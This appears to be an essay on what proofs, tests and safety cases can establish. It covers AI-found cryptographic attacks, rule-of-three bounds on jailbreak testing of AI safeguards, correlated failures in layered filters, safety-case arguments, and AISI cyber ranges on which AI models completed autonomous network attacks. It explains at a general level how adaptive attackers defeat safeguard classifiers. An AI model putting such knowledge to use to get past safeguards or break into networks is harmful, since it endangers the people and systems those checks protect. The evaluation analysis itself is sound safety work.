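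HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

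For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes this as halving the key strength. The exponent fell by 41 percent for HAWK-256, so the halving probably describes how the number of steps grows for larger keys. Those keys remain impractical to attack, and the method doesn't work on other lattice schemes. But HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com later reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

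#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

HAWK was one scheme, but in October 2026 an assumption that computer scientists had used to prove many problems hard turned out to be false. The assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the exponent is always at least some fixed fraction of *n*.

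OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running-time exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, with a computer-checked proof. Theorems that relied on the hypothesis remain correct as statements of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard", but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. It may still be hard, but showing that would require a different argument.

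The practical effect is much smaller than the theoretical one. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a puzzle must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions before OpenAI's method does better than trying every choice. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. A proof about how the required computation grows for very large inputs can thus fail without making any real problem easier to solve. Even if the hypothesis had been true, it would not by itself have shown that a key of a particular size was safe.

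#### The lattice results of November 2026

This gap between growth and the actual amount of computation matters for the lattice schemes that governments are now adopting. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, one containing an attack and three supporting the security of some lattice schemes. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers examines what the attack means for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for agreeing on keys and signing messages.

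The attack needs a large quantum computer. If a scheme has a fixed number of components of size *n*, the attack takes *n* to the power *c* log *n* steps, where *c* is a constant that the theory leaves open. With *n* = 256, as in the standards, and logarithms to base 2, that is 2⁶⁴ᶜ steps, which would be an alarming 2⁶⁴ if *c* were 1 but an impractical 2¹⁰²⁴ if *c* were 16. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components rather than enlarging them, so they don't grow in the way that favours the attack. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

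The favourable results mainly concern lattices without the special structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream schemes that use such lattices, and some of its proofs strengthen their theoretical basis. CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for their security. The proofs will last, but the failed search for attacks is harder to assess without knowing how thorough it was. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

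NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. This advice is sensible because the older systems are easier for a quantum computer to break. CIRG gives the same advice and adds that organisations should combine schemes based on different mathematical problems and make each one easy to replace. If an attacker has to break both schemes in a combination, a false assumption about one of them is not enough to break the combination.

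There may also be less reason to trust some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a US government statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some current systems but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He is a cryptography engineer, but this is an informed guess about what an official document implies. If he is right, it matters for many passkeys too, since they sign with one of these curves.

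### When the proof is about the wrong property

A proof can have an accurate model and true assumptions and still fail to establish everything that was needed. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program's output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that condition. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

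Real specifications have similar gaps. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Böhme reports that its specification missed a case, so security bugs could still appear in programs built from several source files, as most large programs are. Google's image editor for Android is a simpler example, though nobody had proved anything about it. When users cropped a picture, the editor hid the rest but left the data in the file, so someone who shared a cropped photo of a credit card could reveal the whole card. A correct proof that the editor displayed only the selected area would not have prevented this.

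Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to describe a piece of software formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but fixing them did not show that the software was correct. The two work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the remaining work needs experts. Their argument holds anyway, because a checking program can confirm that a proof matches its statement but not that the statement is what users need.

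Experts also find the statements hard to read. According to Böhme, the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce needed a week to understand the proof of seL4's correctness well enough to teach it in two lectures. Ordinary customers will rely on the phrase "formally verified", but Keles points out that people use it for many different things.

Some properties have no agreed formal definition. Böhme asks whether a proof that a machine-learning system is "fair" would establish what people mean by fairness. A filter meant to block harmful answers has the same problem. Its developer could prove that it blocks every answer containing certain words, but an answer can be harmful without using those words.

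### Security claims and counterexamples

Böhme responds to this by proposing that security claims should develop through counterexamples. For proofs, he describes a loop in which engineers prove that a system is secure and then invite people to attack the real system. If an attack succeeds, the engineers find out which assumption, property or part of the model was wrong and correct it. They then repair the system, prove it secure again and invite new attacks. The loop ends when nobody can find another successful attack.

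KRACK fits this account best. Vendors changed their software so that a device would not install a key it was already using. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model of WPA2 that includes key installation, and proved that the repaired protocol meets its security goals. The new claim covers more than the old one, and researchers knew what to add because of the attack. The Theorem project was similar on a smaller scale. Claude found bugs that nobody had noticed for years, and some libraries needed repairs before a proof was possible.

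Spectre fits this pattern less well because, although it showed which property was missing from the seL4 proof, stating that property requires details of how each processor works, which kernel developers don't control. With HAWK, the counterexample ended the design instead of leading to an improved design or a better security claim. That was still a good outcome, because the competition exists to remove weak candidates before anyone depends on them.

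The lattice papers suggest that counterexamples are not the only source of progress in security. Three of the four papers strengthened security claims through new mathematics, without any successful attack. Even without the fourth paper, cryptographers would have good reason to trust unstructured lattices more after November 2026.

Böhme also concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. His examples support only the weaker claim that nobody can rule such flaws out, and he accepts that formally verified systems such as seL4 are among the most secure ever built. Assuming flaws exist makes sense for planning, but it gives no reason to doubt a narrow claim like the one about a single test program, beyond the small chance of an error in the checking software or the model.

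Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse its proof, and that nobody does this for proofs about programs. A billion lines of Rocq would seem to prove them right. Böhme answers that attacks on the real system can serve the same purpose as those readers. This is convincing when an attack is easy to confirm. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it, but its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another result from the same project, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Running that attack would take far too much computation.

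Böhme's loop is weakest at its stopping point, because whether anyone finds a counterexample depends on who is looking and with what tools. Experts examined HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry, and anyone who had stopped then would have accepted the original key sizes.

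## What tests without a failure can show

Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a failure, and the classifiers in Anthropic's public trial went five days without one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that no period without failures, however long, can show that a system is secure. Statistics can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only if the tests resemble the attacks that follow.

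### Why security advice accumulates

When people call something secure, they usually mean that nothing bad will happen to it, and they don't give an end date. A bank password that nobody has guessed in ten years may be safe, or someone may guess it next week. Herley builds his argument on this:

1. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure.
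2. To refute "X is enough for security", someone must find a system that has X and that attackers broke anyway. This happens often.
3. To refute "X is necessary for security", someone must find a secure system without X. By step 1, nobody can identify one.
4. New attacks therefore add measures to the list of advice, and no observation takes any off it.

Herley reports that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the rule that a password needs eight characters with digits and symbols, because anyone who believes the rule can reply that Herley has been lucky so far.

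People also tend to treat a measure that is enough as if it were necessary, because the same evidence seems to support both claims. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a leak at one site from exposing the others. Herley calculates how much a user would have to memorise to do this for 100 accounts, if each password were random and as hard to guess as the results of 40 coin tosses. The user would need to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account, which is like memorising 1,362 digits of pi. Password managers make the advice feasible, but it predates their widespread use.

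Nobody can observe that a break-in is impossible. We could redefine "secure" to mean that a system meets a list of design goals, which anyone can check, but a system that meets them all might still be broken into. Security proofs rest on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. If cryptographers wrongly assume that attackers cannot solve some problem, a successful attack will expose the mistake, but years without a theft won't show that they were wrong to assume attackers can steal a site's password file.

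#### Where the argument goes too far

The first three steps are sound. The fourth is too strong as a description of what happens in practice, because people do drop a measure when the prediction behind it fails. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) gives two examples. The rule requiring digits and symbols in passwords was based on the assumption that users would choose random-looking strings. This was hard to check because sites stored passwords in scrambled form, and few people tried for three decades after 1978. When researchers finally checked, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. Other researchers found that after a forced password change, many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

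Neither result refutes the claim that regular changes are "necessary for security", but they do remove the reason for believing it, which is enough for an organisation to drop the rule. The original reason may have been weak anyway. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a set of lecture slides by Herley, quotes the computer scientist Eugene Spafford's best guess about where password expiry came from. Some US defence contractors apparently calculated roughly that their mainframe would take several months to try every possible password. If the advice had included that calculation, anyone could have redone it for a faster computer.

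A claim that something must happen also becomes testable once it has a deadline. For example, Microsoft's data from 2022 refute the claim that attackers will get into any account without MFA within five months, since about 99 percent of accounts without MFA were not compromised in that time.

#### Claims about measured outcomes

Security advisers often make the softer claim that a measure "improves security", which can be just as hard to refute. Suppose researchers find no difference between people who use the measure and people who don't. Herley lists three replies a supporter could give. The measure may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years. Any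 of these replies may be true, but if a supporter can always give one of them, no result counts against the measure.

Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. For example, the claim "Among accounts whose passwords have leaked, those with MFA will suffer fewer break-ins" could turn out to be false. His argument also doesn't apply to the 99.22 percent reduction in risk that Meyer and colleagues measured, because accounts with and without MFA could have had the same break-in rate. Measuring effects also lets people rank security measures by importance. Without such measurements, experts rely on judgement, and Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on which advice matters most.

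Some researchers think security can't work like this because its opponents adapt. Herley and van Oorschot answer that germs evolve too, and biologists still test their claims. The comparison is a good reason to keep measuring, though it also means that a measured effect can go out of date. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them a policy is wrong. For a claim about a failure rate, statistics can specify that evidence exactly.

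### The rule of three

Suppose a tester attacks a safeguard *n* times and never succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest rate still allowed satisfies

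(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The exact formula is in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to planning small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut for samples of more than 30. It addresses surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

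After 1,000 attempts without a success, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the success rate. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. To support the claim that a safeguard blocks 99.9 percent of attacks, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes about three million.

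If one of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the ceiling would have risen only from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent, so a perfect score matters less than people tend to think.

#### A ceiling is not an estimate

By this standard, 0.3 percent is the highest failure rate that fits the clean run, and the true rate may be zero. The run therefore does not show that the next 1,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of breaking the safeguard. Someone who considered every failure rate equally likely before the test would now put that chance at about 50 percent.

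Treating the ceiling as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company has one safeguard with a measured failure rate of 1 percent and another that has passed 100 tests without a failure. The second has a ceiling of 3 percent, so a manager who compares the two numbers will repair it first, although it may never fail. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they use the rule of three to state how common a side effect is when nobody saw it in the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the result can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about the likely rate and reporting the full range of uncertainty, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice if the prior knowledge is sound,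 but a vendor's confidence in its own product is a poor substitute for such knowledge.

#### Whether the tester would have noticed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Reports about AI safeguards often answer the second question better than the first. FAR.AI's grading program missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks. If a program with that error rate finds no successes in 1,000 attempts, the ceiling on the success rate rises from 0.3 percent to 0.3/0.764, or about 0.39 percent. This correction is small, but it assumes that the program misses successes at random. If the program always misses one kind of jailbreak, running more tests with the same program won't reveal it.

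### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent and represent future attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for patients in a trial, but less so for attackers, who can learn from the results and try something else.

Testers' attempts often aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 attempts consist of 50 methods with 20 small variations on each, and all the variations on a method succeed or fail together. The tester has then run 50 independent trials, not 1,000, and the ceiling is about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

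A harder problem is that the test inputs may not represent the ones an attacker would choose. Imagine a filter that lets through one harmful prompt in 100,000. A tester who picks 1,000 harmful prompts at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that works. An adaptive attacker doesn't pick at random, and once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse it and succeed every time, even though the filter still blocks the same share of prompts. A failure rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs as well as on the system.

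Long before language models, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability differs greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They were thinking of ordinary users, who aren't looking for inputs that make the program fail.

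Attackers also learn, so their chance of success can rise during a test. Anthropic's public trial went five days without a failure. A tester who assumed a constant success rate would have become more confident each day, even though the participants were getting better.

The rule can still be useful if each attacker, rather than each attempt, counts as one test. In Anthropic's private test, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak that beat the classifiers themselves. Under the rule, each participant's chance of success could still be up to 1.6 percent. At that rate, another 183 people with similar skill, time and information would very probably include at least one who succeeds. This is a much more modest claim than a rate per prompt, but it holds however much the participants adapt. It doesn't apply to attackers who are more skilled than the participants or have better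 tools.

### The error in multiplying layers

Developers often put several safeguards in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. The failure rates of two layers can be multiplied only if the attacks that beat the first layer are no better than others at beating the second. In that case, two layers that each stop 99 percent of attacks would together let through 0.01 percent (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

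Suppose that 2 percent of attacks are hard to detect, and that each layer independently misses half of these and stops everything else. Each layer then stops 99 percent of attacks, as advertised. But a quarter of the hard attacks, or 0.5 percent of all attacks, get past both layers. That is 50 times as many as multiplying the two layers' miss rates would predict. The second layer halves the number of successful attacks, whereas the vendor's figures suggested it would cut them to a hundredth.

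Littlewood and Strigini describe this mechanism for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Even if the teams never communicate, an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other experiments confirmed the result. Extra versions improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

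Login systems have the same weakness when two proofs of identity depend on the same thing. At 17 websites, a single SIM swap defeated both the password and the login code.

Testing each layer separately can't reveal this, no matter how many tests are run. The tester has to count the attacks that beat both layers, which takes many attacks. If ten of 1,000 attacks pass the first layer and the second stops all ten, the second could still be missing about a quarter of such attacks. To support the 0.01 percent figure directly, a tester would need to run about 30,000 attacks and have none get through both layers.

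Butler and Finelli show how easily a long test can mislead. Suppose three versions of a control program vote on each output, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

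### Proving very low failure rates

Aviation authorities wanted critical equipment on civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

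They then consider how much a clean test could prove. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A system therefore needs a billion hours of testing without failure, about 114,000 years, to have a one-half chance of running another billion hours without failure. Butler and Finelli examine a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They find that a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

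Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program. Developers who update an AI safeguard after testing it face the same problem.

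A development method's good track record supports only limited confidence in its next project. If the method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure. That is enough to be reasonably confident in the method, but not to claim that its chance of failure is anywhere near one in a billion.

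This doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because many switches had been running for a long time. They could not have established it before the switches went into service.

#### What faster computers changed

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the debate and stood by their main conclusion. They denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although others had attributed figures to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these left doubts about the simulation and the program that judges whether each result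 is correct.

Testing an AI filter on three million requests, enough to support a failure rate of one in a million, would take a computer about three and a half days at a tenth of a second per request. But FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed jailbreaks as successes. At that rate, it would raise about 69,000 false alarms in three million requests even if the filter were perfect, and people would have to check all of them before anyone could report zero failures. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test.

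Littlewood and Strigini also objected to how some engineers had used their work. These engineers argued that authorities were right to certify aircraft software without demonstrating a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, since nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini thought authorities should admit how limited their confidence was and decide openly whether to accept the risk. This seems right, because other evidence doesn't become proof of that failure rate just because testing for it is infeasible.

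### When the argument itself may be wrong

If testing can't support a very small number, the number has to come from an argument, such as a calculation or a proof, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. Let *r* be the stated risk, *q* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *s* the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is

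(1 − *q*)*r* + *qs*.

Suppose experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is about 1,000 times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

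A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one error. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist speaking about collider risks mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall risk.

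The weak point of the method is *s*, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. If *s*, the risk under a flawed argument, were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would be about two in a billion. The Brookhaven case shows that *s* can be small. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument, which used Earth's survival as evidence even though observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A reader who applies the formula should therefore ask how likely the disaster seemed before anyone made the argument, because that is roughly the risk if the argument fails.

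Ord and colleagues argue that an error in a stated risk of one in a billion is far more likely to matter if the true risk is higher than if it is lower, because there is almost no room below one in a billion. The adjustment for possible error is negligible for moderate risks. A possible flaw in Microsoft's method matters little to someone who reads that MFA reduces risk by about 99 percent, unless the flaw is large, but it would matter a great deal if Microsoft had claimed 99.9999999 percent.

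A second argument can help. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls back to about two in a billion. A review of black hole risks at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would decay, that they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also decay, and that even stable, neutral ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments can share a mistaken assumption, just as two filters can miss the same attack, and multiplying their error rates is then wrong.

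The formula also applies to the calculation about layers. Suppose a vendor multiplies the failure rates of two layers that each stop 99 percent of attacks, and reports that 0.01 percent get through. If there is a one in ten chance that the layers share a weakness that raises the true figure to 0.5 percent, a buyer should expect 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 percent, about six times what the vendor reported.

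## Near-impossibility claims in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, other dangerous industries followed, and AI developers have begun to use it. The main conclusion is usually modest, for example that a product poses no unacceptable risk. But it often depends on a nearly absolute supporting claim: that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that tests would have revealed the ability if it existed, or that the test environment would have contained the model. Evidence from 2026 contradicts versions of all three claims.

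### How a safety case is built

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is not a dangerous tool for hackers. They start with a broad claim that nobody could check directly and replace it with narrower ones until they reach a claim that a test result can support. In shortened form:

1. **Top claim:** Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
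2. **Sub-claim:** The model can't help a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could.
3. **Narrower sub-claim:** In a set of hacking exercises, the model scores below the apprentice's level.
4. **Evidence:** The test results, which a second team has reviewed.

Each step needs its own justification. Even if every score is accurate, the third claim supports the second only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers brought out everything the model can do.

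Goemans and colleagues write such doubts into the case as defeaters, reasons that would break a step in the argument if they were true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through the same template and distinguishes three types. If criminals used the model to break into a power company, that would contradict the claim itself. A fault in the scoring program would undermine the evidence. A finding that the exercises don't predict real hacking would leave the scores intact but break the link between them and the claim.

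The template is for an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. If the model could, the developer needs another kind of argument. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will reliably behave well even though it could do otherwise. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest kind and the one developers mostly relied on in 2024.

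The template also makes an absolute claim, that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Nobody can test a model for attacks nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues support the claim with monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. These measures could limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but they can't show that there is no risk of one. They also can't work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

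When Barrett and colleagues filled in this part of the template with invented figures, the claim became much weaker. In their version, the company detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days, and no such attack causes more than $1 billion of damage in that time. This is better than "no risk" because someone can dispute the seven days or object, as Barrett and colleagues do, that the claim counts only money.

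*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The accompanying example is that training makes the model refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. Refusing these requests doesn't make the model unable to cause harm. It may still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone who can modify it may be able to train the refusals away.

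### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The aircraft's manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case the year before that should have identified this danger.

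Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The safety case was supposed to test that assumption, but they treated it as paperwork, made serious errors and left many hazards unresolved. The flying record was evidence that such fires were rare, but nobody could use it to find where fuel might meet a hot surface.

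Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She recommended asking them to show how the system could be unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

Defenders reply that documents like the Nimrod safety case are a misuse of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. In a proper safety case, engineers begin listing hazards at the design stage, change the design in response, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" so that their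 authors would think about danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected that idea.

The defenders are right that the Nimrod's safety case broke the method's own rules. This doesn't fully answer Leveson, because a method has a problem if people under commercial pressure tend to misuse it, even if its instructions are good. A better answer is to have someone who didn't write the case attack it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence lawyer may be one-sided because the prosecutor is too. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not strongly motivated to confirm that the system was safe.

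Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have a related weakness. Most try to justify releasing a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one part of the argument for their safety. AI developers would struggle to meet this standard because they can't yet calculate a model's abilities from their training choices. But the criticism is correct about inability arguments, because the case that a model lacks an ability can be only as strong as the search for that ability.

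### "The model cannot do it"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI compared seven models on it. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best run at any token budget reached step 22. In February 2026, a developer could still truthfully have said that none of these models had completed the attack.

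That statement was out of date by April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer one in six. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that AISI saw these abilities as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer can't keep an inability claim true just by not training its models to hack.

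#### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for models to find. AISI told the model to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password in the research part of the network, and gave it no further guidance.

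AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models, and Zorz adds the typical time and cost:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. A claim that OpenAI's best public model could not break into this network would have gone from apparently true to false in about four months. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

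The result refutes the claim that these models can't get through a well-secured network without human help or a planted route, but it leaves several other claims open. No security team was watching the network, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the security updates issued since September. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

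A mistake in the setup gave the models a further advantage. The router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without any login details. The test is therefore strong evidence of what the models could do after gaining a foothold, but only weak evidence that they could gain one from outside.

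#### How developers worded the claim

OpenAI had stopped relying on inability arguments for its newest models before the Zero Energy results appeared. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. In August 2026 it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. This was good wording because OpenAI admitted that it no longer had enough evidence of inability, without claiming that Astra definitely had the ability.

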